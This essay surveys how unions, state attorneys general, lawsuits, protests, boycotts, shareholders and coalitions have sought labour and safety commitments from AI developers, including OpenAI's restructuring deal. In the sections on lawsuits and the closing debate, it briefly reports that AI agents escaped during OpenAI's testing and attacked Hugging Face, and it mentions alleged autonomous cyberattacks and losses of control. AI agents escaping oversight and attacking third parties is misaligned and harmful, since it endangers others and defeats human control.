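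SAG-AFTRA's film and television actors struck for 118 days from 14 July 2023. They won requirements for consent and payment when studios use digital replicas, and for notice and bargaining before a studio uses a synthetic performer, a realistic AI-generated character that does not resemble any identifiable actor. The union dropped its demand for a share of streaming revenue and accepted a bonus for successful shows instead. But the AI terms let producers use a replica to dub an actor into another language without the actor's consent, and they set no minimum pay for a replica that the studio had not made itself. In its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, the union called the terms "an important starting point". Some members campaigned against the deal because they thought the AI terms were too weak, but about 78% of those who voted approved it.

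The video game strike was longer still, lasting 320 days from 26 July 2024, according to Fuster (2025), *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*. AI was nearly the only thing left in dispute, since the companies said at the start that they had already found common ground on 24 of 25 proposals. Besides the rules on consent and payment per line, performers won the right to suspend their consent during a strike, so that companies could not keep producing dialogue in strikers' voices. They did not win a ban on replicas. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* (2025) reports that 95.04% of voters approved the contract, which also gave performers an immediate pay rise of 15.17%. The rise was less generous than it looks, because the contract's term goes back to November 2022 and performers had waited more than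 two years for it.

A dispute during that strike illustrates how little these contracts involve AI developers. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against a subsidiary of Epic Games with the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces most American private-sector labour law. Epic had put an AI version of Darth Vader's voice into its game Fortnite, with the consent of the late James Earl Jones's family, and the union complained that the company had not bargained over replacing performers' work. The union had no such claim against Google or the start-up ElevenLabs, whose models generated the voice.

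Strikes may also have helped SAG-AFTRA in later talks where nobody walked out, because advertisers had just seen what a strike cost the studios. The union's 2025 contract for commercials also has notice and consent rules for replicas. DLA Piper (2025), whose lawyers advised the advertisers, called it the first major SAG-AFTRA agreement since 2022 reached without a strike.

### The 2026 contracts

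Writers and actors both settled with the studios in 2026 without striking, and both accepted four-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones. The actors' talks took about six weeks, going by the dates in *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), a statement from AMPTP, the studios' bargaining association.

The writers' new AI terms are modest. A studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the Guild, which can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) points out that the studios refused to promise payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* says the change makes such licences "slightly more onerous".

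The Guild had focused instead on its health fund, which was short of money. By the WGA's estimate, the deal will bring in at least $321 million more for the fund over four years, including $280 million in new contributions from the companies. But members will also pay higher premiums and must earn more to qualify for cover. More than 90% of voters still approved the deal, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*. A union can press only so many demands at once, so it may put off demands on AI when members are worried about medical bills.

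The actors got more, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists changes that close gaps left in 2023. Studios will need consent to dub with a replica in films and shows that start shooting in July 2027 or later. Actors now earn at least the day rate for a replica that the studio did not make itself. During a strike, studios may not use a replica for work that needs the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do.

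The hardest argument was over synthetic performers. Many people expected the union to ask for a "Tilly Tax", which the industry named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Producers using such a character would have paid a human actor's wages into a fund. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources called this a nonstarter. In the contract, producers instead state that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a digital replica of a real one. They must notify the union and bargain first. If they break the rules, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human actor would have earned.

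Nobody has defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this helps actors, because a producer cannot know how an arbitrator will rule and the process would delay a production by about a month. His argument is reasonable while the phrase is untested, but the first arbitrator to hear a case could interpret it in producers' favor, which would weaken the deterrent for everyone. The tax would have cost producers more from the start, without requiring the union to prove anything.

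According to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, 91.4% of voters approved the contract, but only 19.3% of eligible members voted, so fewer than one in five endorsed it. The low turnout might mean that members were content or that they were indifferent, and an employer would want to know which when deciding how seriously to take the next strike threat.

The actors' contract also requires notice when a studio sells performances as training data. This clause comes closest to reaching AI developers, but the duty falls on the studio, and only when it licenses the material for money to a company outside its corporate group. As worded, it would not cover a studio that gave its films to a sister company's AI laboratory. To reach developers directly, the WGA, SAG-AFTRA and other entertainment unions filed a court brief on 29 October 2026 supporting the New York Times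 in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Agreements with companies that develop AI

SAG-AFTRA has signed several agreements with small companies that make synthetic voices. In January 2024 it agreed terms with Replica Studios that let performers license copies of their voices for games. Some well-known voice actors objected that nobody had asked them. In August the union signed an agreement with Narrativ, an online marketplace for voices in audio advertising. Performers set their own price, at or above the union minimum, and approve each advertisement. In October the union made a deal with Ethovox, which was building a general voice model from performers' recordings and promised them a share of its revenue for as long as the model was in use.

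The Ethovox deal goes further than anything the studios have accepted, because it makes a developer pay performers for training on their voices. But the voice companies had good reason to agree, since they needed willing performers and union approval helped them stand out from rivals that had copied voices without asking. A frontier developer that has already collected its training data from the internet doesn't need that approval.

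Microsoft, a much larger company, has looser agreements with unions. In December 2023 it announced a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Microsoft promised to teach union leaders about AI, listen to workers while developing it, and work with the federation on training and public policy. It also promised to respect employees' right to join a union, which was probably the most useful commitment because it makes later contracts easier to win. The partnership set no limits on what Microsoft builds or sells.

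Workers at ZeniMax, a game company that Microsoft owns, won a more enforceable commitment. About 300 game testers there had unionised with the Communications Workers of America. In the same month as the partnership, the union announced that ZeniMax had agreed to tell it whenever AI might affect members' work and to bargain over the effects on request. The terms drew on Microsoft's published AI principles, such as fairness and accountability. A full contract followed in June 2025, after members had authorised a strike. The clause made part of a company policy binding through a union agreement, but it protects testers only from AI at work and gives them no say over the models that Microsoft trains.

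### Workers behind a contractor

The people who label data, rate answers and moderate content work more closely with AI models than actors do, but they have won less. Subcontracting is a large part of the reason. A developer typically sets the tasks, the pace and the price it pays a contractor, which hires the workers and sets their wages within that price. If the workers unionise, they bargain with the contractor, which cannot afford to offer much unless the developer pays it more. The developer can also end the contract, which eliminates the jobs.

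A group of contractors who worked on YouTube Music in Texas voted unanimously for a union in 2023. In January 2024 the labour board ordered Google to bargain with them as a joint employer (a company that shares control over another company's staff). Google refused and went to court. In February the contract ended and the workers lost their jobs.

The raters who check Google's AI have had a similar experience. Raters at a contractor called Appen won a pay rise to between $14 and $14.50 an hour in January 2023, after a campaign by the Alphabet Workers Union. A year later Google announced it was dropping Appen. Raters employed through GlobalLogic, who compare and correct answers from Gemini, began organising with the same union. Their chapter had about 60 members by early 2025. That summer more than 200 raters lost their jobs, according to a Wired investigation. Two of them filed complaints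 with the labour board, saying they had been fired for speaking up about pay and conditions. The timing does not prove retaliation, since contractors often cut staff when a project shrinks. Google said GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and were responsible for working conditions.

Content moderators in Kenya have formed a union and gone to court, but they have not yet won a collective agreement. Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, supplied moderators to Facebook and had workers label violent and sexual text for OpenAI at less than $2 an hour. Daniel Motaung lost his job there in 2019 after organising colleagues to demand better conditions. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. More than 180 moderators also sued Meta and its contractors over mass dismissals, and in September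 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal let the case against Meta go ahead although Meta had never formally employed them. A win would make it harder for other developers to leave working conditions to their contractors.

Security guards at AI companies' offices have the same problem. *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (The News International, 2026) reports that they guard the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, but work for security firms such as Allied Universal and Securitas. SEIU-United Service Workers West says the dispute involves roughly 14,000 officers. They authorised a strike on 2 September 2026, after about five months of talks. They complained of low wages, poor training, understaffing and a lack of family healthcare, according to *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage* (Jones, 2026).

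The guards had affected one developer before they voted. In late August Allied Universal warned Anthropic of a possible strike, and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days. *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the union said it knew nothing about a strike. But Anthropic was not part of the negotiations, and the episode suggests that the guards could disrupt little. TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* notes that Anthropic's staff had to be in the office only about a quarter of the time anyway.

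Thousands of security guards walked out on 18 September to demand a path to a $30 minimum wage from 15 contractors and employers (KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026)). No settlement was public by early December.

### Do these clauses make AI any safer?

These contracts protect members' income and control over their own work, but they do almost nothing about the dangers of AI systems. None of them requires a developer to test a model, allow an outside evaluation or delay a release. Some may even give workers a financial interest in AI's success, since a performer who shares in a voice model's revenue earns more if the model sells well.

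Unions can reply that members elect them to do this, and that their work outside the contracts goes further. SAG-AFTRA has campaigned for a federal bill that would protect everyone's voice and likeness, not just actors', from unauthorised copies. The WGA has backed bills that would make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. These bills would benefit the public, though they concern ownership and deception more than the catastrophic risks that many AI researchers fear.

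The criticism is fair of the screen contracts but weaker of the raters. In 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers for Google through Appen, wrote to Congress that the pace of the work could make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous". A clause giving raters enough time to check each answer would improve their working conditions and probably the model's accuracy, but they haven't had the bargaining power to get one.

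The method could also work for safety commitments if a union won recognition at a developer, as staff at Google DeepMind are trying to do. A contract could define what counts as a release, require notice to the people who test the model and guarantee them a minimum number of weeks for testing. An arbitrator could more easily decide whether the company had kept to those terms than whether a synthetic actor adds "significant additional value". Finding an adequate remedy would be harder, because arbitrators usually award money after the event, which can make up for an actor's lost wages but cannot undo harm that a model has already done.

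## What can people outside the companies force?

People outside an AI developer have no labour to withhold and no contract for an arbitrator to enforce. They have to work through someone the company depends on, such as a regulator, a court, its customers, its investors or a legislature. The campaign that has won the most was against OpenAI, which was easier to pressure than its rivals because a charity controlled it and state officials oversee charities.

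### OpenAI and the law of charities

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most work) benefits all of humanity. From 2019 the nonprofit ran a commercial arm that could raise money from investors but capped their profits. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to separate the two. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests, would run the business. The nonprofit would keep some shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

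Two elected officials, Delaware attorney general Kathy Jennings and California attorney general Rob Bonta, could obstruct this plan. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and the state attorney general enforces that duty because the charity's intended beneficiaries are too scattered to do it themselves. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta had powers similar to Jennings's because OpenAI holds charitable assets in California. Campaigners therefore had to persuade the two attorneys general to use their existing powers, rather than get a new law passed.

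Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, had asked Bonta to examine OpenAI's nonprofit status in January 2024. The larger campaign began a year later, when the leaders of 27 Californian foundations and nonprofits wrote to him. The San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025) cites a precedent from the 1990s. When the health insurer Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary, regulators pressed it to fund two independent foundations with more than $3 billion in cash and stock. The head of one of them, the California Endowment, signed the letter.

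On 9 April 2025 the coalition followed the letter with an administrative petition, which obliges the attorney general to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). By the organisers' count, more than 50 organisations signed, including Teamsters and several other labour groups. They asked Bonta to halt the conversion until he had calculated the full value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent charities (San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*). Neither demand concerned AI safety. Fred Blackwell, the foundation's head, said the coalition was not against conversions as such or "wagging our fingers around the good or bad of AI" (KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*).

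A second group, Not For Private Gain, focused its argument on safety. Two weeks after the petition, it published an open letter whose signers included former OpenAI employees. The letter objected to the nonprofit losing control of the company, no matter how much it was paid. Fortune drew the same contrast between the two campaigns at the time.

OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May. The commercial arm would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it. Sam Altman told employees that the decision came "after hearing from civic leaders" and after discussions with the two attorneys general (Fortune, 2025). Ten days later, the company's lawyers told Bonta that the coalition's petition rested on "serious misconceptions" (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025).

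The coalition, now called EyesOnOpenAI, describes itself in *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026) as one of the driving forces that pushed California to investigate. It cannot have started either inquiry, because Jennings opened hers on 9 October 2024, and The Markup (2025) reported six days before the coalition's first letter that Bonta's office was already questioning OpenAI. Elon Musk was also suing to stop the conversion. The attorneys general probably forced the change, since only they could threaten to block the deal. The campaigners made it harder for these two elected officials to approve the original plan quietly.

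### What the two states obtained

Bonta and Jennings agreed in late October 2025 not to object to the revised plan, in return for written commitments. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. A Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can demand safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

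Other terms let the states monitor OpenAI. Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must give him 21 days' notice before it changes its mission or ends the nonprofit's control. Delaware secured a promise that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the company's board. Some terms are much weaker. For example, OpenAI promises only to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", without specifying any measures.

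These promises bind OpenAI more tightly than a published policy would. The California agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, and the Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes over it. In addition, the other party is a state government, which can afford to sue.

Whether the campaigners won depends on what one compares the result with. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) sets it beside both the old structure and the plan of December 2024:

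| | Old structure | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit controls the business | Yes, at management level | No | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

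The group calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the plan but a significant downgrade from the old structure, and points out several weaknesses. Nearly the same people sit on both boards, so directors who must defend the mission against shareholders also owe duties to those shareholders. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year by a two-thirds vote. The right to extra shares rewards the nonprofit for fast growth, which could bias its judgement about a risky release. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told reporters that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)).

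The foundations and unions got less of what they asked for than the safety campaigners did. No independent charity received OpenAI's assets. Two coalition members, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), complain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed that 26% was a fair price. Delaware did hire an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, but the public has not seen a full valuation. In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to reopen the question, and it has since published a one-year scorecard, the *OpenAI Report Card*.

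This method would be hard to repeat against other developers. Google, Meta and Anthropic are not controlled by a charity, so an attorney general has no comparable say over their structure. OpenAI also needed approval by a deadline because it was trying to raise money on conventional terms. A regulator who can delay something a company urgently wants has much more leverage than one who can only investigate afterwards.

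### Taking developers to court

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI again on California's behalf, this time over the July attack on Hugging Face. The suit uses a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Neither depends on OpenAI being a charity. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

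The suit also shows a limit of the 2025 agreement. The Safety and Security Committee's most striking power is to halt a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, before any release. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops models, but to prevent the attack it would have had to know that the test environment was unsafe. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI itself learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

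Campaign groups can use the same business law without waiting for the state. In November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking court orders rather than damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases the case on an alleged series of autonomous cyberattacks and losses of control. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property themselves, so the companies may try to have the case dismissed before anyone examines their safety practices. A victory would bind all five developers and, unlike the restructuring campaign, would not depend on any of them needing something from the state. No court had decided either case by early December.

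### Protest and exposure

PauseAI, a group that wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful models, chose a much smaller target in 2025, Google's openness about safety testing. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and 15 other companies had promised governments to be open about how they test their models, except for sensitive commercial information. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public and called it experimental. The model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, came about three weeks later, and critics said it lacked detail.

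The group first protested outside Google DeepMind's London office at the end of June, with a mock trial of the company. About 60 people attended, according to press reports. The group then got 60 British parliamentarians to sign an open letter, which Time magazine reported in late August. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the day the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to say which outside bodies had tested each model and when. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through safety checks, including some by the British government's AI Security Institute.

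Google did not accept the letter's terms, but it published a model card and a report on severe risks when it released Gemini 3 Pro that November. PauseAI may have helped, but new rules also encouraged this kind of reporting. A European code of practice called for safety documentation from developers, and California had just passed a law requiring large developers to publish such reports by the time they deploy a new model. Google would probably have improved its reporting within a few months anyway.

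The campaign was still well designed. It held Google to a promise the company had already made, and anyone could check the dates. Members of Parliament who would never have endorsed a halt to AI could sign a complaint about a late document. But such a narrow demand also limited what the group could win, because publishing a report on time does not slow AI development.

The hunger strikers of September 2025 asked for far more. Guido Reichstadter went without food for about a month and sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, demanding that the company stop racing towards more powerful AI. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi stopped after a week on medical grounds, and Sheremet stopped after 16 days. They wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop releasing frontier models if the other developers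 did the same.

Neither company agreed. In January 2026 Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. This was close to the statement the London strikers had wanted, but it came four months later, and no public evidence links it to their strike. The condition also meant that he was committing to little, since nobody expected every country to agree.

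A hunger strike might still help other campaigners by making their demands look reasonable, which social scientists call a radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal-rights or climate movement, and some also read about a more radical group. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as damaging property. A radical aim pursued by ordinary means did not increase support. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, although every version described them the same way.

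Extreme protest tactics tend to reduce support for the groups that use them. In six experiments with 3,399 participants, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that actions such as blocking a highway made people identify less with the protesters and lowered support for their cause. A moderate group in the same movement can still gain support while the radical group loses it, but evidence from a real protest suggests that the gain is small. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil activists disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Support for Friends of the Earth, a mainstream environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, mostly among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group, so something else that fortnight could have caused the rise.

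These findings apply only loosely to AI. A hunger striker harms nobody else, so a fast may shock people less than a blocked road and lose the movement less sympathy. The effect also depends on the audience having heard of both groups, and most people could not name one organisation that campaigns on AI. More importantly, all three studies measured public opinion, not whether companies made concessions.

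### Customers

The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026 and asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers objected to the American immigration agency's use of OpenAI's technology and to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee supporting Donald Trump. MIT Technology Review, citing the campaign, reported that about 17,000 people had signed up by early February. After OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract at the end of that month, the organisers' count jumped to 1.5 million and soon passed 2.5 million.

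That count is a poor measure of lost customers, because it includes people who only shared a post or promised to leave. Outside measurements show a real but short effect. Sensor Tower recorded a 295% jump in deletions the day after the news, compared with a typical daily change of 9% over the previous month. New downloads fell by 13% that day and 5% the next. The percentage jump in deletions doesn't show how many people left, but even if all 2.5 million people on the organisers' list had quit, OpenAI would have lost under 0.3% of the 900 million weekly users it had just reported.

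OpenAI nevertheless rewrote its terms within days to rule out domestic surveillance. Research by Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, helps to explain why a company might react to such a small loss. King (2008) studied boycotts of American companies reported in newspapers between 1990 and 2005. King says about a quarter of the boycotts with national coverage won some concession. Companies conceded more often when the press covered the boycott heavily and when their sales or reputation were already declining. The number of people who stopped buying mattered much less, and King says a typical boycott hardly affects sales. In a later study of the same period, he found that a boycotted company's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage.

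QuitGPT fits this pattern fairly well. It got its publicity from a dispute that was already front-page news, and it named a rival, Anthropic, that had just refused the terms OpenAI accepted. Customers could switch in minutes. The boycott couldn't lower OpenAI's share price because the company had no public shares, but a company preparing to sell some has similar reasons to avoid bad press.

The one-in-four success rate that King found is probably too optimistic a guide for other AI campaigns. His sample leaves out boycotts that no newspaper covered, and most of his targets sold ordinary consumer goods. A developer that earns its money from businesses and governments has less to lose when subscribers cancel. A boycott also works poorly for a demand that every developer would resist, such as slowing down, because customers have no slower company to switch to.

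The concessions may also have little substance. McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that the targeted companies publicized their good works more afterwards, apparently to offset the bad publicity. An AI developer under public pressure can announce a new safety fund or advisory council without changing the disputed contract.

### Shareholders

An investor who has held at least $2,000 of an American company's shares for three years can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. The result normally does not bind the board, but a large vote in favour shows directors that important investors are unhappy. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions whose members have pension savings in these companies, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines. The proposal lost by 62.5% to 37.5%. A similar one at Netflix lost by 56.7% to 43.3%, which is high support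 for a proposal that management opposed. At Microsoft that December, about 36% backed a request for a report on where the company gets its training data.

Supporters say investors need this information because lawsuits and scandals over AI could cost them money. Boards answer that they already publish enough, and Apple argued that a report could give away its plans to competitors. The requests asked companies only to describe what they do, so a company can comply fully without changing any of it.

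Shareholder votes are weakest at Alphabet and Meta, two of the companies that train frontier models. Through special shares, Alphabet's founders hold about 51% of its votes and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's, so a proposal they oppose cannot pass. In 2024, proposals on AI and misinformation got less than a fifth of the vote at each company. If the founders all voted against, roughly a third or more of the remaining votes were in favor. Companies can also now leave proposals off the ballot more easily, because in November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, said it would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for doing so.

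In July 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition also asked the SEC to pause OpenAI's planned share sale, or attach conditions to it, until the company disclosed the risks of its unusual structure. Aguilar and Bracy warn investors that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board, and that the law requires it to put its mission above the share price. They treat this as a danger, but for safety campaigners it is the best feature of the arrangement. If investors take the warning seriously, they may press OpenAI to weaken the nonprofit's powers, and the coalition would have undermined part of what the attorneys general obtained.

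### Broad coalitions

Other campaigns try to show lawmakers that limits on AI are popular with voters of every kind. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, announced on 4 March 2026, has 34 principles under headings such as keeping humans in charge and corporate accountability. The Future of Life Institute helped to coordinate it. Signers included the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Ralph Nader, a veteran of the left, according to Dawn. It calls for labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. (The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which shares a founder with the institute, is a separate body.)

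This breadth makes a campaign harder to dismiss as partisan. A Republican senator who ignores Public Citizen may listen to Bannon, and a Democrat may do the reverse. A broad campaign also introduces organisations to each other. Three of the four nonprofits that sued the developers in November endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which supplied one of their lawyers. The signers may have known each other already, but the declaration gave them common demands months before the lawsuit.

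The declaration leaves out demands that would split its signers. It does not call for a halt to data centres, which divides the unions, or an end to the use of AI in deportations, which Bannon was unlikely to sign. It appeared within days of OpenAI's Pentagon contract but does not ask companies to refuse such contracts. It does call for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Demands about distant systems can be easier to agree on than demands about a contract that some signers' political allies support.

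Team Human's petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, goes further and makes a single demand, for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Signers also give a postcode so that the organisers can forward their names to their local representatives. Video makers such as Mark Rober and the channel Kurzgesagt lead the campaign, and its organisers advertise their combined audience of more than 300 million subscribers. This figure counts people once for each channel they follow, and it measures subscriptions rather than signatures.

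The video makers want a slowdown for different reasons. One cites the July attack on Hugging Face, another misinformation, and a third the environment and the decline of critical thinking. A slowdown agreed between governments might do little to address the last two video makers' concerns, because existing models can spread false stories and use electricity. People who signed for those reasons could stop supporting the effort if governments negotiated over the most advanced systems and left today's products alone.

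The *Declaration* and Team Human both treat the loss of human control as a central danger. Many other campaigners distrust this language, and distrust the companies even more. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors objected in 2023 that an open letter calling for a pause in AI training dwelt on imagined future minds while companies were already exploiting workers and concentrating power. The People's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which more than 90 groups backed, takes a similar position. In the AI Now Institute's announcement, its sponsors emphasise harms from AI in hospitals, schools, policing and immigration enforcement, and want communities to be able to rule out some systems entirely, a power that a global slowdown would not give them. When company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*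 (2026) noted that "doomerism" was going mainstream and warned readers not to rely on the executives who had taken it up.

Critics argue, in part, that talk of catastrophe helps the companies, because it advertises how powerful their products are and makes the machine sound responsible for its makers' choices. The July attack weakened their claim that the danger was imaginary but strengthened their point about responsibility. The California Department of Justice makes the same point in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which mocks "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blames OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models without proper oversight. People who disagree about extinction can support that argument, and it identifies a company that a court could hold liable. The two camps also overlap more than their rhetoric suggests, since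 Public Citizen and the American Federation of Teachers backed both the People's AI Action Plan and the *Declaration*.

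## How do these campaigns differ from ordinary union organising?

An ordinary trade union mainly tries to improve working life for the people it represents. A campaign for safety commitments asks a developer for something that mostly benefits others, such as civilians an army might watch or people affected by a badly tested model. This difference affects who joins, what pressure they can apply and whether the company has to answer them.

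| | Ordinary union organising | Campaign for safety commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Staff in the bargaining unit, members or not | Mostly the public, including people who never hear of the campaign |
| What it demands | Better pay, shorter hours, job security, fair discipline | Limits on use, more testing, outside evaluators, slower development |
| Where its leverage comes from | Stopping work together | Scarce skills, bad publicity, votes, regulators |
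| Who belongs | Anyone in the workplace who will join, whatever they think of AI | People who agree with the demand, often from several companies |
| Whether the employer must negotiate | Yes, after recognition, on a limited list of subjects | No |
| How long it has to last | As long as there are agreements to renew and complaints to pursue | Sometimes only until the company decides |

To win recognition, a union needs support across a whole workplace, including from people who like the company's policies or don't care about them, while an open letter needs only the people who agree with it. Amazon's climate group got national attention in 2025 with the support of fewer than one employee in a thousand, which would be too few for a union to win any ballot. But once a union wins, it also bargains for the colleagues who voted against it, so the company cannot easily dismiss it as a vocal minority.

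The Alphabet Workers Union has features of both these campaigns and ordinary unions. Eidelson (2021) reported in *Google employees unionize, escalating tension with management* that the union would admit every employee and contractor, collect dues, pay organisers and elect a board. Google had no duty to negotiate with it. The first members to get bargaining rights were Google Fiber contractors in Kansas City, who voted 9 to 1 for the union in 2022, according to Fortune (2022). Even then, the duty to bargain fell on a staffing company, BDS Connected Solutions, rather than Google.

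### Why do few technology workers join unions?

Citing the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Steinhorn puts union membership at 3.7% in computing and mathematical jobs, against 10% elsewhere. This comparison overstates the gap, because about 10% is the rate for the whole American workforce, including government employees, about a third of whom belong to unions. The private-sector rate is roughly 6%, so membership among computing staff is only a few percentage points lower than among other private-sector workers. Whatever keeps membership low across American companies, such as employers' resistance, probably matters more than anything specific to technology.

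The rest of the gap may have more to do with how easily people can change employers than with high pay, the usual explanation. Well-paid people may see little for a union to win, but most American airline pilots belong to one despite median pay above $200,000 a year, and Boeing's engineers went on strike for 40 days in 2000. A pilot's pay and routes depend on seniority at one airline, so moving means starting again near the bottom, whereas for years a software engineer with a grievance could take a similar job elsewhere.

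That would help to explain why interest in unions grew once the layoffs began. *Google Workers*, a page by the Communication Workers Union (CWU), traces the union's British campaign at Google to the job cuts of early 2023. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), current and former Google employees also said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power.

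Share options, which Steinhorn traces to Hewlett-Packard's stock incentives in the late 1930s, may also discourage employees from starting a union. People who own part of a company may not want to damage it. But United Airlines employees owned 55% of the airline from 1994, and its pilots still refused overtime in the summer of 2000, which led to thousands of cancelled flights. Those pilots already had a union, so shares may still discourage people from starting one.

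None of this explains why staff at Google DeepMind in London organised. They are well paid, hard to replace and, by Steinhorn's account, have had no layoffs for years. Their belief in the company's mission helped to start the union. A developer quoted in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) said that people who had signed up to better humanity "feel quite betrayed" by the company's military work. Such belief may have the opposite effect at Anthropic. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's employees trust their founder and mission more than people at other developers do, and implied that this holds back organising there.

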